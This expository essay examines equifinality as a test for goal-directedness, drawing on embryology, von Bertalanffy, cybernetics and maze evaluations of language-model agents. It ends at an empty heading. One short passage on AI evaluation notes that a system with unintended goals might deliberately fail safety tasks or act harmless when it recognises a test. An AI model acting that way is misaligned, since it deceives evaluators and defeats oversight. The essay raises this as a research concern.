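# Equifinality as a test for goal-directedness, from embryos to trained policies

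## What equifinality is and how it could reveal a goal

A system shows equifinality when it reaches the same end state from many starting points and by many routes. If someone moves a sleeping dog a few feet, it still finds its water bowl when it wakes. But nudging one of the rolling balls on a billiard table changes where the balls come to rest. A natural explanation is that the dog has a goal and the balls don't. Biologists and philosophers have treated this sort of difference as evidence of purpose since the 1890s, when the embryologist Hans Driesch divided sea urchin embryos and still got whole larvae. AI researchers now use similar reasoning to ask whether a trained system is goal-directed, meaning that it acts to bring about some outcome, though accounts differ on what else the term requires.

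Lancaster University's glossary entry *Equifinality* describes a many-to-one relation, in which many possible initial states lead to a single final state. That "single" state can cover a range of outcomes. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) gives the example of a football match, where the ball may start anywhere in the stadium and the final state is the ball in the goal. The scorer counts the goal the same wherever the ball lies in the net. So before any test, somebody has to decide which end states count as the same.

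### Other senses of the word

In multifinality, the converse of equifinality, one start leads to many ends. Psychologists who study how mental disorders develop use both terms. Cicchetti and Rogosch (1996), in *Equifinality and multifinality in developmental psychopathology*, point out that different developmental paths can lead to the same disorder, and that the same adverse event can lead to a disorder in one person but not in another.

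Hydrologists use "equifinality" in another sense. A model that predicts river flow from rainfall has many adjustable parameters, and quite different settings often fit the measured flow about equally well. *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis* (Beven, 2005) applies the word to cases like this, where many models are acceptable and the data cannot easily rule any of them out. In this sense, many models correspond to the same data, whether or not the river itself converges on a particular state.

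Beven also mentions an older use of the term in geomorphology, the study of landforms. Similar landforms can arise from different processes and histories, so the landform alone may not show which history produced it. This loss of history is a problem for a geologist trying to reconstruct the past, but it is the evidence that someone testing for goals looks for.

### The test as an inference

To test for goal-directedness, an experimenter picks an end state that the system seems to head for, then starts the system from several different places and pushes it off course or blocks its path along the way. If the system keeps arriving at the same end state, the experimenter concludes that it is directed at that state.

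The two manipulations correspond to two older terms, plasticity and persistence, which Lee and McShea (2020) illustrate with a homing torpedo in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*. The torpedo shows plasticity by reaching the target ship whether the crew launches it from the south or from the west. It shows persistence when the sounds of passing whales draw it off course and it returns to a path toward the ship once they have gone. *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2022) lists plasticity, persistence, equifinality, concerted action and negative feedback among the operational marks of a goal. In negative feedback, the gap between the present state and a reference state drives action that shrinks the gap.

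Reaching the same end from different starts can be evidence of a goal because, if a system only ran through a fixed sequence of movements, every difference in its starting state would lead to a difference in its end state. If the differences disappear, something must have compensated for them. That may be a goal or something else, so the test is an inference to a likely explanation and can go wrong in two ways.

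Things without goals can pass the equifinality test. A marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever it is dropped, and hardly anyone thinks it has a purpose. Philosophers call this problem overbreadth. Lee and McShea give a less obvious case: something that wanders at random along a line or across a plane, with no boundaries or repelling forces, will eventually reach any given spot from any start. Random wandering therefore passes the test too, given unlimited time, so a tester has to ask how often or how quickly chance alone would produce the same result.

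The test can also give a negative result for systems that do have goals. People have searched for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone, but they would not have converged on either from any starting point. The philosopher Israel Scheffler used such cases in 1959 to argue against the theory that goals work by feedback from the goal object, but they are as much a problem for a test based on where a system ends up. The same problem arises when a goal is impossible or when the system is too incompetent to reach it.

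Making a test stricter to exclude systems without goals tends to increase the risk of excluding systems that have them. Heylighen excludes the marble by counting only systems far from equilibrium, roughly those that need a continuing flow of energy to stay as they are. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), a study of self-moving patterns in an artificial-life simulation called Lenia, objects that this restriction also excludes Lenia's "creatures", which satisfy many of the classic criteria, because the simulation has no explicit energy variable. Whether excluding them is a mistake depends on whether one thinks they have goals, and there is no agreed answer for cases like this.

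### States, trajectories and basins

The mathematics of systems that change over time, dynamical systems theory, supplies a more exact vocabulary. A *state* is a description of the system at one moment, in whatever terms matter. For a house with a thermostat, the temperature may be enough. A *trajectory* is the series of states that the system passes through. In the simplest case a fixed rule f turns each state into the next:

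s(t+1) = f(s(t))

Suppose the state is a single number and the rule is to halve it at each step. Starting from 8, the trajectory runs 8, 4, 2, 1, ½; starting from −100, it runs −100, −50, −25. Both approach 0. If someone adds 30 to the number partway through, it still approaches 0. Now suppose the rule is to add one at each step. Two trajectories that start three apart stay three apart, and the effect of a disturbance never shrinks.

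Zero is an *attractor* of the halving rule: a state, or a set of states, that trajectories from nearby approach and do not afterwards leave. The *basin of attraction* is the set of all starting states from which the system gets there. For the halving rule it is the whole number line, but most basins have an edge. The marble goes back to the bottom of the bowl unless someone flicks it over the rim. (The Lancaster glossary reserves many-to-one behaviour for non-linear systems. This seems too strict, since halving is a linear rule. Each single step is one-to-one, and the starting points run together only in the long run.)

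The *target set* is the set of end states that an observer takes the system to converge on. It has to be small compared with the basin, because if the two coincide, the system has merely stayed among the states where it began. A target set can still be a range. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* gives the example of human body temperature, which must stay between roughly 35 and 40 degrees Celsius. The target set can also move. A heat-seeking missile has no fixed destination, but if the state is the distance between missile and plane, the missile converges on zero, as the halving rule does.

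In this vocabulary the two halves of the test look like one, because disturbing the course is another way of varying the start. Adding 30 to the number partway through has the same effect as starting again from the new number. Lee and McShea similarly remark that persistence can be understood as a tendency to move toward the goal from any point. Both halves are still worth doing in practice, because an experimenter rarely controls the whole state. For example, a delivery robot might store a separate list of moves for each of a hundred starting points and reach the same door from all of them. If someone pushed it a metre sideways halfway along, it would keep following its list and hit a wall, because the push changed its position but not its place in the list.

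### Agents, policies and rewards

In AI, the system under test is usually an *agent* together with its environment. An agent is a program that takes in information about its situation and chooses actions. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that it uses to pick an action in each situation. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to a stopping point.

A maze drawn on a grid is the standard small example. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, set theirs out as a *Markov decision process*, the usual mathematical form for such problems. It has five parts:

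- a set of states, here the cells of the grid (49 in their smallest, which is seven by seven);
- a set of actions: up, down, left and right;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action. In this maze chance plays no part: the agent moves to the neighbouring cell if it is open, and stays put if there is a wall;
- a *reward*, a number that the environment returns for each step, for instance 1 for arriving at the goal square and 0 otherwise;
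- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. At 0.9, a reward of 1 discounted over ten steps counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. In the test, the target set is the goal square, and the basin is the set of cells from which the policy reaches it.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The agent plays many episodes, and the training procedure adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. This does not show that the trained agent wants reward, or wants what the designer had in mind when writing the reward down. Reward shapes the network during training, and a finished policy can run without it. Suppose the goal square sat in the bottom right-hand corner of every training maze. A policy that heads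 for the goal square and a policy that heads for the corner would have earned exactly the same reward, so the reward record cannot show which one training produced. When a policy competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations, researchers call it goal misgeneralization.

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI that had not been trained in their mazes. They gave it the map as text and prompted it to navigate to the goal square one move at a time. They capped each episode at one and a half times the length of the shortest path and measured what fraction of the model's moves were optimal. That fraction fell steadily as the grids got larger and had more walls.

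The model probably had as much of a goal in the large maze as in the small one, and was just worse at finding the way. Arghal and colleagues warn that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than the absence of goal-directed behaviour. Mistaking limited capability for the absence of a goal is the most common form in AI of the second of the two errors. The researchers kept the whole map visible partly because they had seen language-model agents, including the most advanced ones, do badly in mazes they could only partly see, with a lot of pointless backtracking.

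In one check that avoids this difficulty, they mirrored, rotated or transposed each maze, or swapped its start and goal. Each change moves the starting point without changing the maze's size, wall density or shortest path length. The model's behaviour showed no statistically significant difference on any of their measures. This is better evidence of goal-directedness than a success rate on assorted mazes, because a harder maze could not have caused a drop in performance.

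### Why anyone wants a behavioural test for AI

Knowing an agent's goal lets people predict what it will do in situations nobody has tried. Someone who knows that a torpedo homes on the sound of a ship can predict that it will turn when the ship turns, even if no ship has ever turned in a trial. A log of past runs would not be enough to predict this, and developers mostly have only such a log, because they can test an AI agent in just a tiny share of the situations it will meet. If they correctly identified the agent's goal, they could foresee the outcome even where they could not foresee how the agent would reach it. This matters most if they did not intend the goal.

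A behavioural test requires only the ability to set up situations and watch, so the same procedure applies to an embryo, a bacterium or a network whose parameters nobody can read. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy thought that equifinality separated organisms from physical devices. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Equifinality* notes that computer models of equifinal behaviour have blurred that distinction, which helps anyone who wants to use the test on machines.

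Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that current evaluations of AI agents focus largely on performance outcomes and neglect the behaviour that produces them. They want researchers to observe and perturb agents as behavioural scientists do with other behaving systems. For example, the delivery robot would score perfectly on a benchmark made up of its hundred starting points, but one push would expose a flaw that the benchmark misses.

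Arghal and colleagues are less confident in behaviour alone as evidence of a system's goals. A system with goals its developers did not intend could behave well, or deliberately fail a safety-relevant task, whenever that served those goals. Varying the starting conditions does not help much if the agent can recognise a test, because the tester may only be seeing it converge on looking harmless.

### Three questions

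Whether a system has a goal, which goal it has, and how strongly it pursues that goal are separate questions that are easy to confuse.

The most contested question is whether there is a goal at all. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that goals need not be intrinsic properties of agents, and that goal-directed behaviour may emerge from the interaction between an agent and its surroundings. They also argue that behavioural methods depend on exact definitions of "goal" and "agent" that break down outside toy examples. Lee and McShea avoid the issue by measuring persistence and plasticity in systems that people already agree are goal-directed, and they do not set a minimum score for counting as goal-directed. Leaving the question open may matter less for prediction than it seems. If treating the torpedo as aimed at the ship correctly predicts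 launches nobody has tried, it does so whether the goal belongs to the torpedo alone or to the torpedo and the sea together.

Even when a system clearly has a goal, we may not know which one. The dog may be after water, that particular bowl, or the cool corner where the bowl stands. Starting the dog from different places can't distinguish these goals, but moving the bowl would help. This is equifinality in the hydrologists' sense, because many goals fit the same behaviour just as many models fit the same river.

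Arghal and colleagues found a small example of this in a maze with two equally short paths to the goal and a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in a matched maze without a key. It generally headed for the goal square but was also drawn to the key, which a tester who recorded only the final square would have missed.

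The strength of a system's goal-directedness depends on how much disturbance its convergence survives. Two dogs may be after the same bowl, but the one that goes round through the garden when the door is closed is more strongly goal-directed than the one that gives up. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* interprets Heylighen's proposal to mean that a system is goal-directed to the extent that perturbations do not push it out of its basin of attraction. Strength may need more than one measure, because Lee and McShea found that persistence and plasticity are partly independent. A system may recover well from being knocked off course and still do badly when it starts from far away.

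## Sea urchin embryos, open systems and different starting points

In the late nineteenth century, the German biologists August Weismann and Wilhelm Roux proposed that a fertilised egg contains a complicated invisible structure, and that the embryo develops by breaking it up. Each time a cell divided, they thought, the two daughter cells received different pieces of the structure, until each cell had only the piece that determined what it would become. On this theory, an embryo should be far from equifinal, because destroying half of its cells at the start should leave half of the body missing at the end.

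In 1888, Roux waited until a frog's egg had divided into two cells, killed one with a hot needle and watched the other, which grew into half an embryo. In *The Foundations of the Physiology of Development*, Driesch compares the result to a fully formed embryo cut in two with a razor. Roux also got three-quarter embryos by killing one of the first four cells, and quarter embryos by killing three. But *Experimental Embryology* (1909) records that the missing half sometimes formed later, supposedly from a reserve of the hereditary material, so whether an observer saw half an embryo or a whole one depended partly on when they stopped watching.

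### Shaking, squeezing and fusing

Driesch agreed with Roux and set out to confirm his result. He used sea urchins, whose eggs survive rough treatment, and planned to separate the embryo's first two cells instead of killing one. Kearl, in *The Potency of the First Two Cleavage Cells in Echinoderm Development*, describes the 1891 experiment. Driesch put about a hundred two-cell embryos in a small glass container with a little seawater and shook it hard for five minutes. Only about ten cells came apart each time. If he shook too early, the embryos came out misshapen, and if he shook too late, the next division had already begun. He collected about fifty separated cells, of which thirty survived the first few divisions.

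At first the separated cells developed as Roux's theory predicted. Each divided as though its partner were still there. When a normal embryo would have had sixteen cells, each of these had eight, arranged in half of the normal pattern. By the first evening each had become an open hemisphere of about two hundred cells, and Driesch noticed that the rim was bending inwards. The next morning he found small but complete hollow balls swimming. He still expected half-animals, perhaps with half a gut down one side. Instead the balls became complete gastrulas (the stage at which the gut forms) and then complete plutei, the free-swimming larvae of the sea urchin, normal in everything but size.

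Some embryos separated only partly and grew into conjoined twins. UNSW Embryology's *H. Driesch manipulating blastomeres of sea urchin eggs* reproduces Driesch's drawings of them.

Roux was not persuaded. He replied that shaking injures cells, that an injured cell needs some way to heal, and that every cell therefore carries a reserve plan for the whole organism. This argument is hard to refute with any experiment that wounds the embryo.

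Another of Driesch's experiments suits this purpose better because it removed nothing from the embryo. He pressed sea urchin eggs between two glass plates, flattening them without killing them. The nuclei could then divide only along the plane of the plates, so the eight-cell stage was a flat sheet instead of the usual two rings of four. When he released the pressure, the next division produced two stacked sheets of eight, and nearly every nucleus had different neighbours than usual. Oxford University Press' *Squeezing the Conditions of Specification* explains that some nuclei that would normally have gone to the gut-forming region ended up where the outer layer forms. The larvae were still normal, which would not be expected if each nucleus held different instructions for development. Driesch concluded that a cell's position in the whole largely determines what it becomes. He later fused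 two embryos and got a single giant one.

Shaking and fusing varied the starting point, from half the usual material to double, while squeezing varied the route. All three led to the same end state if dwarf, giant and ordinary larvae count as the same. They do for an embryologist who wants to explain form and not size.

### Why the frog gave a half

Driesch thought the results might disagree because frogs and sea urchins differ, or because the dead cell in Roux's experiment stayed attached to the living one and interfered with it. In 1910 the American zoologist Jesse McClendon fully separated frog cells and got results like Driesch's. Kearl takes this to mean that the two animals do not differ in any relevant way and that the result depended on keeping both cells alive.

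The dead cell clearly mattered in the frog, but I doubt it is the full explanation.

The American biologist T. H. Morgan repeated Roux's operation, leaving the dead cell in place. The surviving cell made a half embryo when he left the egg undisturbed and a whole one when he turned the egg over. Driesch proposed that turning the egg let the contents of the living cell flow into a new arrangement. Sea urchin experiments gave similar evidence. Driesch's shaking had killed some cells without detaching them, and when an embryologist deliberately repeated Roux's design on sea urchins a century later, the living cell developed just as a separated one does.

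So a frog cell can make a whole embryo if its contents can rearrange, but a dead neighbour seems to prevent this if the egg is left undisturbed. A sea urchin cell rearranges either way. In comb jellies, which are marine animals that resemble jellyfish, an isolated cell develops into a half-larva. In 1895, Driesch and Morgan produced the same defects by slicing material off the side of the egg without touching its nucleus.

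This is a problem for anyone who treats a failed test as final. A tester who knew only Roux's experiment would have concluded that frog embryos do not converge, and the choice of perturbation would have caused that mistake.

### Driesch's argument for entelechy

Driesch came to believe that no physical mechanism could explain how his larvae developed. He started from the difference between what a cell does become and what it could become. Each cell of an undisturbed two-cell sea urchin embryo makes half a larva, but if the cells are separated, each can make a whole one. He called a group of cells *equipotential* if each cell could form any part of the body. The group was also *harmonious* if the parts they formed always fitted together into one well-proportioned whole.

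In such a *harmonious equipotential system*, he argued, the fate of a cell X depends on three things:

fate of X = f(s, l, E)

Here s is the size of the piece of tissue, l is the position of X within it, and E is whatever stays the same in every case, including the normal proportions of the body. His favourite illustration was *Tubularia*, a polyp that looks like a tiny sea anemone on a stalk. If someone cuts off the head, a stretch of the remaining stalk turns into a new one. The same bit of stalk may become a tentacle or stay a stalk, depending on where the cut falls. (Shorter pieces make smaller heads, though Driesch admitted that the proportion is not strict.)

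Driesch tried to identify E by elimination. He argued that it could not be an outside influence, because nothing outside the embryo specifies which cell should do what. Nor could it be the breakdown of some complex chemical, since a skeleton has bones of many shapes made from one material. The remaining candidate was a machine, by which he meant any definite three-dimensional arrangement of physical and chemical parts. But any sufficiently large piece of the system could produce a whole body, so every such piece, including those that overlapped, would have to contain the complete machine. He thought that no machine could remain the same after losing arbitrary parts or having its parts shuffled. He concluded that E was not physical and named it *entelechy*, after Aristotle's word for something that has its end within itself.

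According to Principia Cybernetica Web, equifinality led Driesch to vitalism, the doctrine that physics and chemistry cannot account for life. But Driesch did not treat equifinality alone as proof of vitalism. He held that apparent purpose shows only purpose until someone has ruled out a machine as the explanation.

Driesch's argument fails where it rules out a physical mechanism, as a hypothetical row of thirty identical lamps shows. Each lamp has its own battery and the same small circuit. The circuits pass signals along the row to count the lamps on either side, and each switches its lamp on if it is in the middle third, so lamps 11 to 20 light up. If the row is cut in half, lamps 6 to 10 light up in the left-hand piece and lamps 21 to 25 in the right-hand piece. The middle third also lights up if the lamps are shuffled or two rows are joined. Lamp 8 is dark in the long row and lit in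 the short one, so its fate depends on the size of the row and its position in it, as in Driesch's formula, and E is just the circuit.

Driesch dismissed as absurd the idea of a machine that was complete in every part. It would be absurd for one large structure spread across the embryo, but each part can hold a small copy of the same instructions, and nearly every cell in an animal does carry a full set of genes. Because Driesch argued by elimination, wrongly ruling out this alternative undermined his conclusion.

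Entelechy also explained little. Driesch thought some eggs recover from damage better than others because of the physical consistency of their contents. Since he used physics to explain the failures and entelechy to explain the successes, it is hard to see what result could have counted against entelechy.

### The direction of the cut

Driesch's argument also relied on the claim that a whole develops whatever the direction of the cut. His separated sea urchin cells could not establish this, because they all came from cuts in the same general direction. The egg has an upper and a lower pole, and its first two divisions run from pole to pole, like the cuts that quarter an apple, so each of the first four cells gets some of the top and some of the bottom. The third division is the first horizontal one.

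In the 1920s and 1930s, the Swedish embryologist Sven Hörstadius made the missing comparison between halves cut in different directions. Embryologists by then had gentler methods than shaking. As Hörstadius recounts in *Isolation and Transplantation Experiments*, Curt Herbst had discovered that seawater without calcium loosens the contact between cells. Hörstadius himself cut eggs and embryos with fine glass needles. When he cut from pole to pole, both halves could form small, complete pluteus larvae. When he cut across the middle, the upper half typically became a hollow ball covered in cilia, with no gut, and the lower half became a misshapen larva with too much gut.

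The two kinds of half contain about the same amount of material, so quantity cannot explain the difference. A piece seems to need something from both ends of the egg. In dynamical terms, halves with material from both ends lie inside the basin of attraction of the whole larva, and the upper half lies outside it. Driesch knew of some specialisation at the lower end of the egg but thought that the embryo could partly compensate for it. Hörstadius's result is what one would expect if recovery depends on physical differences within the egg, though it does not show that *Tubularia* has the same limits. A defender of entelechy could say that entelechy needs the right materials, but then the materials explain much of the outcome.

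### Who coined the word

The term "equifinality" more likely originated with Driesch than with Ludwig von Bertalanffy, the Austrian biologist who founded general system theory and whom Bionity credits with the term. Driesch was using the word by 1908, in connection with a paper of his from 1902. Von Bertalanffy was born in 1901, so he cannot have coined it.

He used it for something slightly different, though. When a *Tubularia* stalk starts to make a new head, two rings of tentacle rudiments appear. Driesch cut off the outer ring and found that different animals, even from the same colony, formed the head in different ways. Some completed the head from the remaining ring and then grew the missing part. Others dissolved what was left and began again, and still others split the remaining ring into two. Here the same start led to the same end by several routes, whereas von Bertalanffy stressed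 different starts. The modern definition covers both. Driesch suspected that hidden differences in age or metabolism decided the route, in which case the starts were not quite identical.

### Von Bertalanffy's physical answer

According to Drack's *Ludwig von Bertalanffy's Organismic View on the Theory of Evolution* (2015), von Bertalanffy thought that Driesch had asked the right questions but went outside science to answer them. Von Bertalanffy's own answer begins with the fact that organisms are *open systems*, which constantly take in matter and give it off. He showed in *General System Theory* (1968) that quite simple open systems reach a steady state that does not depend on where they started.

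A stripped-down version of his model has one substance, such as a sugar, at a fixed concentration A outside a cell and a varying concentration Q inside. The sugar seeps in at a rate proportional to the difference between the two, and the cell breaks it down at a rate proportional to Q:

dQ/dt = k₁(A − Q) − k₂Q

The left-hand side is the rate at which Q changes, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that set the speed of intake and breakdown. Collecting the terms in Q gives

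dQ/dt = k₁A − (k₁ + k₂)Q

The concentration stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at

Q* = k₁A / (k₁ + k₂)

The starting concentration, Q₀, does not appear in this expression. To check that the cell actually gets there, write D for the distance from the steady state, Q − Q*. Substituting this into the equation gives dD/dt = −(k₁ + k₂)D, so the distance shrinks by the same proportion in every unit of time. The full solution is

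Q(t) = Q* + (Q₀ − Q*)e^(−(k₁ + k₂)t)

The start matters only through the last term, which fades away.

Suppose k₁ = 0.3, k₂ = 0.1 and A = 100. The steady state is 30/0.4 = 75. After 10 units of time, e⁻⁴, or about 1.8%, of the original distance from the steady state remains. A cell that began at 10 has risen to about 73.8, and one that began at 150 has fallen to about 76.4. The equation contains no entelechy, and nothing in it represents 75 as a target.

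Growth can work in much the same way. Von Bertalanffy assumed that an animal builds tissue in proportion to a surface, such as the lining of its gut, and breaks tissue down in proportion to its weight. Building outpaces breakdown while the animal is small, until the two balance at a final weight that depends on the rate constants and not on the initial weight. He gives the example of rats whose growth stopped at the fiftieth day because of a vitamin deficiency, but which still reached the normal adult weight after returning to a normal diet.

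The final concentration does not depend on the starting concentration, but it does depend on conditions such as the rate of breakdown. If breakdown speeds up, so that k₂ rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the concentration settles at 60 instead of 75. The lower concentration inside the cell draws in more sugar, and intake rises from 7.5 to 12 per unit of time. Von Bertalanffy called this sort of response "adaptation". But the concentration does not return to 75 unless k₂ returns to its old value, so the cell is not defending that level in the way a goal would suggest.

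### Whether closed systems can do it

Von Bertalanffy contrasted open systems with closed ones, which exchange no matter with their surroundings. He sometimes wrote as if only open systems could reach the same final state from different starting points. This is too strong, because the marble in its bowl does so even though no matter enters or leaves.

The same thing happens in chemistry. Take a sealed vessel in which a substance switches between two forms, P and R. Suppose R turns into P at a rate of 0.3R, and P turns back into R at a rate of 0.1P. If the total amount is N, then R is N − P, and

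dP/dt = 0.3(N − P) − 0.1P

This is the equation for the open cell, with N in place of A. With a total of 100, P settles at 75 whether the vessel starts with all P, all R or any mixture.

The two systems respond differently to added material. If someone adds 30 units to the open cell, it returns to 75 because the outside concentration is still 100. Adding 30 units of P to the sealed vessel permanently raises the total to 130, so P settles at 97.5. The closed system's final state therefore depends on how much material it contains, but not on how that material was initially divided.

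Von Bertalanffy proved a narrower claim than the ones he made in his looser statements, and his proof is correct. In a closed system some total, such as mass or energy, stays constant. If two starting states differ in that total, their end states must differ in at least one respect, so a closed system cannot be equifinal in *all* its elements. It can still be equifinal in a single element, which is usually what a tester records.

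Being open also does not guarantee convergence. A gas burner with the gas running is an open system, but whether it burns steadily or stays unlit depends on whether someone struck a match. Von Bertalanffy allowed for open systems that grow without limit or oscillate, and his result covers only certain systems that reach a steady state. Openness is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the kind of convergence a tester looks for, and it cannot distinguish organisms from devices.

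Von Bertalanffy's model answers Driesch on one point by showing that a physical process can reach the same end from different starts. It does not show how half an embryo makes a gut and a skeleton, because a concentration is a single number and cannot describe the shape of a larva. Drack reports that von Bertalanffy himself thought three-dimensional form could not follow from concentrations alone. Von Bertalanffy also said that his general equations do not explain particular cases.

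Bertalanffy suggested why the power to recover has limits. In a young embryo, he thought, all the parts influence one another, so the whole can readjust when something is lost. As development proceeds, the parts become more independent and more like the fixed components of a machine, so losing one leaves a permanent gap. Drack and Pouvreau (2015), in *On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy's "General Systemology"*, explain that he therefore put regulation through the interaction of all the parts first and considered regulation through fixed arrangements, including negative feedback, a later addition. For this reason he regarded cybernetics, the science of feedback and control, as a branch of his own general theory, though many cyberneticians regarded his theory as a branch of cybernetics.

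## Feedback and the correction of disturbances

Driesch and von Bertalanffy mostly asked what happens when a system starts from somewhere unusual. A tester can also leave the start alone and interfere with the system on its way. The Scottish marine biologist E. S. Russell, in *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (1945, reprinted 2018), thought this told more. He gave five marks of goal-directed activity:

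- action stops once the organism reaches the goal;
- action usually continues if it doesn't;
- the organism may vary what it does, trying another method if one fails, or relying more on one method when another is weak;
- the same goal can follow from different beginnings and by different routes;
- conditions limit the activity but do not determine it.

The fourth is equifinality, which Russell thought was not enough because lifeless systems can show it too. He considered persistence, and the use of other means when the usual ones fail, more distinctive of life.

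Many of his examples involve disturbances. The northern flicker, a woodpecker, commonly lays five to nine eggs. When someone took one egg a day and always left one in the nest, a flicker in Massachusetts laid 71 eggs in 73 days. A dung beetle rolls its ball with its long hind legs. If it loses them, it uses its middle legs and the stumps, but without its front legs it is helpless. A rabbit that has lost blood makes new red cells until the count is normal. If an experimenter quickly replaces the blood by transfusion, the rabbit does not make extra cells, which suggests that the response depends on the number of cells and not on the injury.

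*Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube, responds in several ways to a stream of irritating particles. It usually bends away first. If the particles keep coming, it briefly reverses the beating of its cilia, the tiny hairs that draw in water, then contracts into its tube. Eventually it breaks loose and swims off. Russell thought that the ability to change behaviour in light of earlier results was essentially psychological, and he denied that any mechanism could explain the directedness of living things. But two years before he wrote this, three other scientists had argued that some machines already behaved purposefully.

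### Purpose as feedback from the goal

Arturo Rosenblueth was a physiologist, Norbert Wiener a mathematician and Julian Bigelow an engineer. During the Second World War, Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device did not succeed, but Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the work led Wiener to think of purpose as reducing the gap between the present state and an intended one.

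Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, applied this idea to animals and machines alike. They counted any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, and divided it up by a series of yes-or-no questions:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object itself supply the energy for what it does? | a running cat | a thrown stone, a soaring bird |
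| Can an observer interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal? | a homing torpedo | a roulette wheel, a clock |
| Do signals from the goal change the movement while it is under way? | a homing torpedo | a frog striking at a fly |
| Does the object act on a forecast of where the goal will be? | a cat that runs to where the mouse is going | an amoeba that follows a moving source |

Each question applies only to behaviour for which the previous answer was "yes". They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event. They thought a clock has no goal because its orderly movement has no particular final condition.

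Their most influential claim was that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, like the torpedo's. They noticed that feedback can fail if the correction is too strong. A machine that overshoots a moving light gets a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots further the other way, and swings more widely each time until it misses. They compared this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand shakes more and more as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. These patients clearly have a goal, but they fail to reach it because of the feedback that was supposed to define having one.

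The claim also fits badly with the table, which classes the frog's strike as purposeful behaviour without negative feedback. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that some signal from the goal is necessary at some time, and the frog does see the fly before it strikes. But they defined negative feedback as control of the movement by the present error, which the strike lacks. If an experimenter moved the target after the movement had begun, the torpedo would adjust and the frog would miss. So it seems better to say that feedback explains how a system corrects its course, and to leave open whether every goal needs it.

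### What the definition left out

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the American philosopher Richard Taylor attacked nearly every step of the argument in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). He noted that under its definition of behaviour, a perfectly still object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. His more important objection was that the paper never explains "correlation", on which its definition of a goal depends. Almost anything ends up in some definite relation to something else, as a clock's hands do when they line up at noon.

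Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify a machine's goal without tacitly relying on the purposes of the people who made or used it. On this view, a torpedo is aimed at the ship because somebody wanted to sink the ship.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950), Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that Taylor seemed to "emphatically object" to almost everything in their earlier paper. They held that if purpose is a useful notion for living things, it is equally useful for machines that show the same observable behaviour. They also had a good answer about designers, which was that a weapon might be organised to kill innocent victims, contrary to its designer's intentions (Tugby, 2024, *The property of goal-directedness*). Its behaviour would then be a better guide to its goal than those intentions.

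They also criticised Taylor for not saying what he thought purpose was. He accepted this and proposed that purposeful behaviour involves a desire for some future state and a belief, perhaps an unconscious one, that the behaviour will help bring it about. This fits people well, and it explains why we needn't watch ourselves to find out what we are trying to do. But it gives a tester nothing to measure in an embryo or a torpedo. The dispute continues. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, argues that goals must originate in an agent and that the cybernetic account left the agent out.

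Israel Scheffler's objection is harder to answer. A person can look for a Holy Grail that doesn't exist, and a cat can crouch at an empty mousehole, but in neither case does the goal send any signals. Scheffler added that if we drop the requirement that the goal send signals, we can no longer tell what the goal is, because the cat's crouch is equally consistent with waiting for a mouse and waiting for a bird.

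One response is to ask what the cat would do if a mouse came out. Tugby argues that the obvious ways of turning this into a definition either face counterexamples or become empty. Testing the cat is easier than writing such a definition, because a tester can release a mouse and watch what the cat does. The tester can also plant a convincing cup and see whether the Grail seeker stops searching.

Another response is that the signal need not come from the goal. When a thermostat in a 10-degree room is set to 25 degrees, there is no 25-degree room to send it a signal. The thermostat compares its reading of the present temperature with a setting it already contains. Yin (2013), in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, blames Wiener for hiding this possibility by drawing the comparison outside the organism, which made the organism look like a device that merely reacts to errors. Yin places the standard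 of comparison, or *reference*, inside the animal.

This removes the need for a goal object, but it doesn't fully explain a search. A thermostat's error shrinks as the room warms, whereas the Grail seeker learns only that each cup is the wrong one, which doesn't help them decide where to look next.

### Directive correlation

In *Analytical Biology* (1950), the biologist Gerd Sommerhoff defined goal-directedness as a particular relationship between an action and its circumstances, which he called *directive correlation*. His definition requires neither feedback nor a signal from the goal.

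Take a goalkeeper facing a penalty. The kicker's run-up affects where the ball goes. It also affects where the keeper dives, because the keeper is watching it. The keeper makes a save only if the dive matches the shot. Write k for the run-up, b(k) for the direction of the ball and v(k) for the direction of the dive. The dive is directively correlated with the shot, with respect to making a save, if

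v(k) matches b(k) for every k in some range of possible run-ups.

The two must vary together because of a shared earlier cause, and the result must occur only when they match. A keeper who always dives left would save every penalty from a kicker who always shoots left, but there would be no directive correlation, because the dive would have been the same if the run-up had been different. Sommerhoff's definition therefore depends on what would have happened as well as on what did. Directive correlation also comes in degrees, since the match may hold over a wide or narrow range of run-ups.

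The definition covers both the frog, which commits itself before it strikes, and the torpedo, which corrects itself continually. An experimenter can apply it by varying the common cause and checking whether the action changes appropriately. However, the definition still ties having a goal to being able to reach it. Nothing the Grail seeker does would produce the Grail, so there is no set of matching pairs.

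### A machine that changes its own connections

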